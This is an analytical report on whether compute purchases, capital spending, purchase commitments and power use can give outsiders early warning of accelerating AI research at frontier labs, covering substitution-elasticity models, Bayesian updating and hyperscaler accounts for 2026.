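# Compute purchases, capital spending and power use as external indicators of AI progress

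## What outsiders want to detect and what they can see

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use it in their own research to write code, run experiments and trace faults. If better AI speeds up AI research, a company could move well ahead of anything its public products show. Governments, investors and rivals would like to know when that happens, but they cannot observe the research directly, so they have to follow its inputs. AI research runs on very large numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and a great deal of money, and a company can hardly buy all this without leaving records. Outsiders can use its accounts, trade figures, building permits or satellite images to estimate its compute purchases, capital spending and power use, which makes these quantities candidate external indicators of AI progress.

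"Compute" means both the capacity of a set of computers and the amount of calculation they do. Training is the calculation that produces an AI model. Inference is the running of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a customer. Internal inference is the running of models for a developer's own staff and for research agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little human help. A developer's research compute is what it uses for experiments, training and internal inference, and the rest serves customers. Frontier labs are the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

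### Acceleration before any product shows it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research, anywhere from suggesting hypotheses to running the whole process. Research acceleration means that progress becomes faster than its earlier trend. A lab can automate much of its research yet accelerate only a little. According to Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That estimate compares Anthropic's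 current speed with its speed without AI, whereas outsiders who want to detect acceleration need a comparison with the past. If the remaining problems are getting harder, AI help might only keep progress at its earlier pace.

A lab's staff can use a new model as soon as it exists, before anyone outside the lab can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect labs to do more of it. A model that can do the work of AI researchers replaces a lab's scarcest and most valuable labor, and keeping the best model internal also keeps it from competitors. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, but which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release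 stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The improvement over the company's best product was noticeable but smaller than the jump earlier that year, and Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to sell. Model 2 is therefore good evidence of a gap between what a lab has and what it sells, but weak evidence that the gap is widening.

A lab's internal use of AI can change within months. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside developers pay. By then the research organisation as a whole was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Most of the rise in spending came after early July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that staff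 had just received the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a model changed daily work at a frontier lab before the public could use it, and outsiders know this only because OpenAI chose to publish a chart.

Outsiders need other indicators because they depend on the labs' goodwill for information. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the public evidence on AI research automation as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. It warns that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the most informative measures, such as the number of experiments that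 agents run or the share of code they write, are proprietary. Outsiders also need to detect acceleration before a lab automates everything. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that the report's argument overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation.

The workshop's participants disagreed about how far this will go. Some expected the gains to compound, while others expected progress to stall on tasks that AI cannot do or on a shortage of compute. Toner and her co-authors found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence, so even good data from inside the labs might not settle the dispute in advance. Data from outside the labs is meant only to give some warning that the pace has changed.

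### From money to research

Several steps separate a company's money from its research results, and the public record thins out toward the end.

| Step | What happens | Public traces |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | A company commits its earnings, borrows or sells shares | Accounts, debt and share offerings, announced deals |
| Chip order | It orders chips, or rents capacity from a firm that has them | Chipmakers' sales, contracts for later purchases |
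| Building | Contractors put up a data center | Permits, satellite images |
| Power connection | The site gets grid power or its own generators | Utility and permit filings, visible equipment |
| Working capacity | The chips run | Occasional company figures, outside estimates |
| Division among uses | Managers share out capacity among experiments, training, internal inference and customers | Scattered disclosures |
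| Research results | Staff and agents find better methods and train better models | Whatever the lab releases or publishes |

Most of the money at the start of the chain comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimates that capital expenditure on AI, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from others, and raising money creates additional paperwork.

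However, the owner of a chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from hyperscalers and specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave. Growth at these two labs therefore tends to appear in other companies' accounts, mixed with unrelated business. Google DeepMind's parent company owns an enormous stock of chips, but the share it gives the lab is unknown. Much of the world's AI compute goes to neither frontier research nor frontier products, so a global total can change for reasons unrelated to the labs.

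Construction is the hardest step to conceal. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, tracks sites, the largest of which went from empty land to operation in under two years. Even at that speed, a lab cannot get more compute this month from a building it has not started. The delays along the chain limit how early any warning can be.

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing capacity, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts these as 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. Electrical power is a rougher measure of capacity, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. OpenAI has disclosed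 that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and about 1.7 million H100e. During 2025, the lab's power use roughly tripled, while its computing capacity grew about four and a half times.

Outsiders can see little of the next step, how labs divide their compute. Chan and colleagues propose that labs record this, because a rise in internal inference relative to inference for customers could help to distinguish automation from ordinary company growth. They also rate the data as highly sensitive, which makes regular publication unlikely. The division can change substantially while the total stays nearly the same. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads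 that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of that reduction, and the total hardly changed, so measuring the site's electricity use from outside would probably not have revealed the shift.

### A trend that is already steep

The quantities outsiders can see normally grow so fast that growth alone is no signal. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending has quadrupled every year, which roughly accounts for the increase, so the higher figure is not evidence of a break with the past.

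A departure from trend, meaning a difference between a reading and the value that earlier readings led one to expect, could be a signal. If the trend is 2.5-fold growth a year, or about 26% a quarter, a 40% jump in sales of computing capacity in one quarter would put them only about 11% above their expected level. The estimates themselves can be more uncertain than that. For OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 28% below the central figure to 25% above it. Errors that recur in every estimate partly cancel when one looks at growth instead of level, so growth is less uncertain than those percentages suggest, but a departure of a tenth would still be easy to mistake for noise.

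Identifying the trend takes judgment. Quarterly additions of capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT's release, and anyone who includes that year in the baseline will see the present as a slump. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also estimates that total available capacity, as distinct from new additions, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things over different years, but an analyst who picks the baseline after seeing the latest data can find a departure from trend in almost any quarter.

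### How far one reading should move the odds

Suppose an analyst does find a departure. How much it matters depends on a comparison that is easy to skip. The likelihood ratio of a reading is the probability of seeing it if research is accelerating, divided by the probability of seeing it if research is not. To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

odds after the reading = odds before × likelihood ratio

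In an invented example, an analyst thinks acceleration at some lab is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then the lab's landlord reports unusually high capital spending. Such a report would have a probability of 60% if research were accelerating and 50% under ordinary commercial growth. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 1 and the probability of acceleration rises from 50% to about 55%. An analyst who had started at 10% would end near 12%. The absence of such a report would be just as unhelpful. Its probabilities are 40% and 50%, a ratio of 0.8, which would lower the probability of acceleration from 50% to about 44%. Evidence ten times as probable under acceleration as under ordinary growth would raise it from 50% to 91%.

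Weak readings can add up if they are independent. Four readings with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 2.1, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 67%. But the chip order, building permit, grid connection and capital spending for a new data center all follow from one decision to build it, so they should be counted together as one piece of evidence.

For each indicator, then, we need to know whether acceleration changes the reading, which gives the numerator of the ratio, and whether anything else changes it as much, which gives the denominator.

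An acceleration in AI progress may not show up in compute purchases at all. Better algorithms might make a lab want more chips or let it do more with those it has, and economic models of research differ on which. A lab's internal inference could also grow from 1% of its capacity to 4% while its total capacity stayed on trend. Epoch AI found that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in 2026, while the world's new computing capacity was doubling every nine months.

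Many other causes can move these indicators. The computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, far above the 26% growth expected from the general trend. The company shipped about 65% more chips, and the chips were more powerful, so the increase has a commercial explanation. Records from inside a lab have the same problem. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, alongside heavier use of coding agents, but OpenAI pointed out that its available compute had also grown a great deal. Chan and colleagues raise the same problem with compute's share of a lab's research budget, which should rise as AI takes over work from people but would also rise if the lab paid for larger training runs.

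## Whether faster AI research makes companies buy more compute

Faster research could lead a lab to buy more compute or less. The lab will want more chips for experiments if AI agents produce ideas faster than it can test them, but it can get further with the chips it has if the agents find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how easily research labor can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Nobody has a good measurement of this elasticity for AI research, but a standard formula shows how much the outcome depends on it.

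### What one more chip is worth

Economists often model production from two inputs with a function in which the elasticity of substitution is constant:

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

For AI research, Y is the pace of progress, C is the compute available for experiments and L is research labor, human or AI. The parameter a sets the weight of compute relative to labor, and r sets the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use about s% more compute per unit of labor. When s is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much adding the other helps. When s is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

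Consider an invented lab with a = 0.5, and with C, L and Y all starting at 1. Let r be −0.2, so that s is about 0.83. AI agents now multiply the lab's research labor by ten while its compute stays the same:

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−0.2)]^(−5) ≈ 2.8

Research goes 2.8 times as fast. If labor grew without limit, the second term in the brackets would vanish and Y would approach 0.5^(−5) = 32, so without more compute this lab could not exceed 32 times its original pace.

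The lab's appetite for chips depends on the marginal product of compute, meaning the extra progress that one more unit would bring. Differentiating the formula with respect to C gives

∂Y/∂C = a(Y/C)^(1 − r) = a(Y/C)^(1/s)

While C is fixed, the marginal product of compute therefore rises in proportion to Y^(1/s). In the example, it becomes about 3.4 times as large. If compute were easier to replace, with r = 0.5 and s = 2, the same tenfold increase in labor would speed up research more, by a factor of 4.3, but would raise the marginal product of compute by a factor of only 2.1. The table shows two more cases.

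| r | s | Pace with ten times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor | Marginal product of compute with ten times the labor | Marginal product when the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 3.5 times | 2.6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | none | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 times | none | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |

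The last column compares labs that have accelerated equally. Demand for compute rises more at labs where compute is harder to replace, so outsiders would see more of the acceleration in those labs' orders.

How much a lab would pay for another chip depends on how much it values further progress, as well as on the chip's marginal product. Suppose the value of an additional unit of progress is inversely proportional to the pace, so that a lab moving twice as fast values the next unit half as much. The amount it would pay for compute is then proportional to Y^(1/s − 1). After the tenfold increase in labor, it would pay about 23% more if r is −0.2, the same as before if r is 0, and only about half as much if r is 0.5. On this assumption, a lab with s above 1 might speed up a great deal and order fewer chips. A race between labs would counteract this, since each would have reason to keep valuing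 progress highly.

### Limits of the formula

The formula treats labor and compute as separate inputs, but AI labor also uses compute. A lab that wants more AI labor may therefore have to buy more chips, even if labor can easily replace the compute used in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways AI can improve as a researcher. Greater capability lets it do more of the tasks in research, while greater efficiency lets it do more work per chip on tasks it can already do. With a fixed stock of chips, greater capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks.

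The two kinds of improvement should therefore look different from outside the lab. A more efficient model supplies extra labor on chips the lab already has, so there is no purchase to observe, while a more capable model creates new work for chips and gives the lab a reason to buy more. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency is the tighter constraint 80% of the time. More chips relax that constraint just as greater efficiency does, so the result suggests that an accelerating lab would be short of compute to run its AI researchers.

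A lab can also take chips from other uses. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts this figure among the best evidence for acceleration. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Growth from such a small base could have come from moving existing chips, with little effect on orders for new ones.

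Chip shortages also complicate the link between demand for compute and the amount bought. When manufacturers cannot quickly make more chips, higher demand raises prices before it raises quantities, so a lab that wants twice the compute may just pay a higher price for the chips it can get.

The formula also assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why it might not. A second factory can add output by making the same goods as the first, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because people can use an idea as often as they like once someone has had it. If labs find it hard to divide research among many more agents, extra compute is worth less to them than the table suggests.

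### Estimates from four labs

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. If labs choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff, their choices reveal how readily they trade one for the other:

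ln(C/L) = constant + s × ln(wage/price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation with a separate constant for each firm and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs had increased their compute per employee by a larger proportion than the change in relative prices, as buyers do when two inputs are close substitutes.

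Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different measure of what researchers need. An experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so the useful input may be the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. They measured this as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

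The two results come from the same labs in the same years. They conflict because the price of a unit of compute fell, while models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier experiment rose relative to a researcher's wage. The labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute as these experiments became more expensive, which implies that they found it hard to replace compute with researchers.

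Neither estimate is very reliable, and the second is further weakened because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI had spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, is therefore constant in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so some of its very close fit is automatic. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

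There is reason to doubt the ratio of one to three. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one. The categories may not match exactly, but the gap is large. The error would matter little if its size stayed constant over the period, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did. The data also end in 2024, and the analysis assumes that AI contributed no research labor until then. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive.

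Which estimate is right matters a great deal for interpreting chip orders. With an elasticity of 2.58, a lab that doubled its pace on fixed compute would get only about 31% more from an extra chip than before. If the elasticity is near zero, the lab could hardly have doubled its pace without more experiments. It might still not need to buy chips, because it could shrink its largest training runs and use the freed capacity for experiments.

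### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Compute purchases would be least useful as an indicator if software improvements alone accelerated AI progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this is plausible once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. A lab could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers' discoveries would improve the AI that does the research, which would then make further discoveries without new hardware.

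Ideas also get harder to find, which weakens the loop. Eth and Davidson therefore compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. If doubling cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of progress leads to a larger one and the pace keeps rising; otherwise, it slows. One of their measures comes from image recognition, where the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell to one eighteenth of its 2012 level by 2017. After looking at several areas of software, they conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort.

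They hold hardware constant to isolate the effect of software, although they expect hardware to keep growing in reality. They conclude that rapid software progress would soon make measures based on computing power out of date for the leading developers. Governments would then have to follow these companies' research progress and test the models they use internally.

The main objection is that researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments need chips. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that software-driven acceleration would last only until a lab ran short of compute and had to obtain more. They point out that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of the software fields they compared, each at three to four times a year. They also take an elasticity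 of 0.7 from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing, and estimate that complementarity this strong would end the acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. This historical pattern is suggestive, but labs with plenty of chips had little reason to look for advances that didn't need many.

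Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using the same production function and equal weights as above, he shows that an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit research to roughly six times its present speed, however many brilliant AI researchers were added. He finds a limit below ten times implausible, because a lab with unlimited talent could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, since a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running an experiment at a smaller scale.

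He also doubts that the estimates are strong enough evidence for the critics' argument. In studies of factories, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, which is weak evidence about the effect of having workers who are cleverer or think faster. And compute, the input assumed to be fixed, can effectively grow, because a lab whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

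That last argument fails if only experiments near the size of frontier models count, because those experiments need more compute as the models grow. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade. Frontier-sized experiments must therefore have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a fair point about the world, but an individual lab could have kept up its number of these experiments by buying chips faster than everyone else.

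Davidson prefers values of r between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute barely limits research until labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. He estimates a 10–40% chance of a very rapid software-only acceleration, in which effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year.

The range corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which is still on the complementary side. An additional chip would be at least twice as productive as before for a lab that doubled its pace. Even if research could accelerate without more compute, as Davidson argues, labs would have a strong reason to buy more.

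Newer modeling has not settled whether the loop would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Staff at Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is too high, but they also expect the productivity gain per point to be rising. In an October 2026 paper based on trends in efficiency and in the length of tasks that AI can complete, Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. But Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the need for experimental compute, so the model can't be used to answer Erdil and Barnett.

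Both sides have weak evidence. Ho and Whitfill argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one possible experiment, which would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and measure how much progress each makes. It would be expensive, and only a lab could do it at the relevant scale. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

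Existing estimates don't clearly show what caused past progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years in which software and compute grew together, so gains credited to better software may have depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, greatly improves large training runs but helps small ones relatively little. Researchers are also hard to count, because a narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the labs used, while a broad one includes many who contributed nothing. The growth models have a track record only in economies that grow by a few percent a year, and an AI research boom would be far outside that range.

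### Better algorithms and total spending

In an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett argued that algorithmic progress was more likely to increase spending on compute than to reduce it. In early 2025, many commentators expected demand for chips to fall because DeepSeek had trained its competitive V3 model with about a tenth of the usual compute. Barnett gave two reasons to expect more spending instead. Better algorithms usually make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a stronger model. They also make AI services cheaper and better, and if those services can replace other things that companies pay for, especially human work, companies will shift spending toward them.

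The record so far fits the view that faster AI research makes companies buy more compute. The compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of roughly three each year, while spending on compute has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era. This does not prove that the first trend caused the second. Investors might have spent as much or more if algorithms had improved slowly, since labs would have needed more chips to reach the same results.

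Barnett acknowledges that cheaper computing doesn't always raise computing's share of the economy. Computers grew from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% by 2000. Their share then declined after the dot-com crash even though computing kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Something similar could happen to AI if it never gets much beyond chatbots. If AI can do most human work, Barnett thinks compute's share of national income could eventually rise from the 0.6% that went to computing hardware when he wrote to around 60%, the share that goes to wages now.

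The elasticity in his argument describes how readily customers replace other goods and services with AI, whereas the one in the production function describes how readily a lab replaces compute with research labor. A lab could find compute easy to replace in research and still buy enormous amounts of it because customers want its products.

A lab can plan a larger training run as soon as its managers know of a secret algorithmic advance, but customers cannot respond until the advance reaches a product. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, though they note that investors' expectations currently finance much of the labs' spending. Investors cannot respond to a secret advance either, unless the lab tells them about it privately. Much of the extra spending that Barnett predicts would therefore come after the period in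 which outsiders most need a warning.

### What the competing views predict

If compute is as hard to replace as Erdil and Barnett suspect, a large and lasting acceleration should show up in purchases. A lab would gain so much from each additional chip that it would try to buy well above its earlier trend, and without new capacity its research would soon reach a limit. Years of ordinary purchases would then be good evidence that no such acceleration had occurred. Smaller accelerations could still happen without a visible change in purchases. With r at −0.4, close to Erdil and Barnett's figure for manufacturing, a lab could double its research pace on the same chips with about five times as much research labor.

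Davidson's range also implies that labs would strongly want to buy more chips, but a lab that could not get them could go much further before reaching a limit. Outsiders should therefore expect purchases to rise if research accelerates, but should not be very reassured if purchases stay flat. If Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate is right, labs would want only modestly more chips for experiments, and most additional demand would come from running the AI systems that do the research. By Barnett's argument, purchases would rise in nearly every case, even if research does not speed up and AI products just keep selling.

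An outsider who cannot choose between these views has to average over them. Suppose, for illustration, that purchases rise above trend in 50% of cases under ordinary commercial growth. If research accelerates, the chance is 80% when compute is hard to replace and 50% when it is easy. For someone sure that compute is hard to replace, the likelihood ratio for acceleration is 1.6 if purchases rise above trend and 0.4 if they do not. For an outsider who thinks the two cases are equally likely, the ratios are 1.3 and 0.7. If that outsider starts with a 50% belief in acceleration, it moves to about 57% after an above-trend rise and about 41% without one.

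## Capital spending and purchase commitments in company accounts

Quarterly accounts are the natural place to look for a rise in compute purchases, since companies listed in the United States have to publish them. But the same servers appear in the accounts at several stages, under different names and sometimes years apart. Capital expenditure (capex), the figure most news reports use, covers only one of those stages.

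### From contract to depreciation

Suppose a company signs a contract in January 2027 for $600 million of servers, to arrive a year later. The servers don't exist yet and the company owes nothing for them, so this purchase commitment appears only in the notes to its accounts, as part of a larger total. If the supplier wants $60 million in advance, the company records a prepayment, an asset that represents its right to future goods. Most of the capex comes in early 2028, when the company pays for the delivered servers. The servers may then sit unused for months until a building or grid connection is ready. Once they are running, the company spreads their cost over the six years it expects to use them. It records $100 million a year as depreciation, an expense that lowers profit although no cash leaves the company.

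A finance lease resembles a purchase on credit. The lessee gets most of the asset's useful life or pays nearly all of its value, so it records the asset as its own, depreciates it and pays off the debt. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and the lessee records its cost as a steady running expense outside capex. A cloud computing contract usually isn't a lease unless it gives the customer control of particular machines. If it isn't a lease, the customer records an expense as it receives the service.

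### The third quarter of 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at just over $210 billion for July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Treatment of finance leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | Included in this figure |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | Left out |
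| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | Full value counted when the lease begins |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | Principal counted as Meta repays it |

Alphabet and Microsoft gave their figures on earnings calls. Meta's figure comes from its financial report, as quoted in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Amazon's figure is Fitzgerald's total, which includes finance leases, whereas the company's own forecasts cover cash capex. Microsoft's growth rate follows from the combined total and the other three companies' rates.

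These definitions can give very different capex figures for the same building. If each company took on a $3 billion data center under a ten-year finance lease, Microsoft would report $3 billion of capex at once, Meta would report roughly $75 million a quarter and Alphabet would report none. Leaving out finance leases has had little effect on Alphabet's capex figure so far. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) reported repaying $318 million on finance leases, less than 1% of that quarter's capex.

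Microsoft's method makes its capex figure sensitive to other companies' building schedules. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed part of the third quarter's result to delays in capacity from third parties and expected capex above $50 billion in the following quarter. Microsoft's slower growth than Alphabet's is therefore poor evidence about either company's research, because late deliveries account for some of the gap.

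Amazon's total has a different problem, because it includes warehouses and everything else the company builds. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65% of the total. Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, which doesn't match his own figures, possibly because he calculated the two on different bases. If his growth rates are right, spending outside AWS rose from about $11 billion in the second quarter to nearly $28 billion in the third, and this rise would make up two thirds of Amazon's whole increase. Some of that spending may have gone to AI hardware for Amazon's own products, but the total doesn't show whether it did.

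### Alphabet's spending and its promises

Most of Alphabet's $51.4 billion in capital spending went to technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure spending paid for servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% paid for data centers, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If all the capital spending had gone to infrastructure, the servers and networking equipment would have cost about $33 billion and would add about $5.6 billion a year to depreciation. Depreciation responds slowly to a surge in buying because the cost is spread over these useful lives.

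The split between equipment and buildings helps indicate when spending will add capacity, since a data center adds none until equipment is installed. In July, Alphabet planned to put around 60% of its 2026 spending into servers, according to S&P Global (2026), so the third-quarter mix leaned slightly more than planned toward equipment that could soon be running. But assets can take a long time to enter service after Alphabet buys them. At the end of June, it held $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. That equals nearly nine months of capital spending at the second-quarter rate, although not all of it is computing equipment.

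Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, 18 times its capex for the quarter, according to its quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The contracts cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights. According to the June filing, $707.0 billion of commitments were then in contracts with more than a year to run. Most of that money was for long-term supply agreements, which secure future production of infrastructure and inventory components and which Alphabet generally expects to fulfil through 2030. Some energy contracts run until 2054, and they generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum supply whether or not it uses it.

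If Alphabet spread its $924 billion of commitments evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030, it would pay about $217 billion a year, only slightly more than the $195–205 billion of capex it forecasts for 2026. Alphabet said on its earnings call that it expects capex to rise significantly in 2027, but the size of the commitments would also be consistent with almost no growth.

The change from one quarter to the next is more useful. Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*, reported $811 billion at the end of June. If that figure covers the same kinds of contract, the balance rose by about $113 billion in three months, more than twice the quarter's capex. Even this understates the new contracts, because each delivery removes an old commitment from the balance:

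new commitments = closing balance − opening balance + commitments fulfilled

If suppliers fulfilled $40 billion of earlier contracts during the quarter, for example, Alphabet would have signed about $153 billion of new ones.

Capex and the stock of assets not yet in service are the better guides to capacity in the next few quarters, because the equipment already exists or is close to completion. New commitments are more useful for estimating capacity in 2028 and later, since capex doesn't include projects that nobody has started to build. New commitments are also the first of these figures to change if a company suddenly decides that it needs more compute.

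Alphabet's purchase commitments overstate its own future capacity because some of the hardware will go to other companies. On its earnings call, Alphabet said that buying inventory to support sales of TPU systems had reduced its cash flow in the third quarter. Chips that it buys to resell are recorded as inventory rather than capex, so its capex understates how much AI hardware it buys. Rijo also lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Alphabet pays these only if the other party fails to, so they belong in neither its purchase commitments nor its capex.

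### Capacity outside capex

A company can also secure a data center years ahead by leasing it. Until the lease begins, the future rent appears only in the notes to the accounts. At the end of June, Alphabet had $85.2 billion of leases due to start between 2026 and 2031, primarily for data centers. By the end of September, the total for data centers and energy was $130.5 billion. Alphabet's definition of capex excludes the rent even after these leases begin.

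Meta has gone further by sharing ownership of some data centers with other investors. According to Fitzgerald, it owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. Meta's share of the cost is about $8.2 billion, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether even that will appear in its capex. Other investors are funding the remaining $32.8 billion. Meta's capex would therefore leave out most of the construction cost, which would appear gradually as rent instead. Capex would still include any servers Meta buys for these sites when it pays for them.

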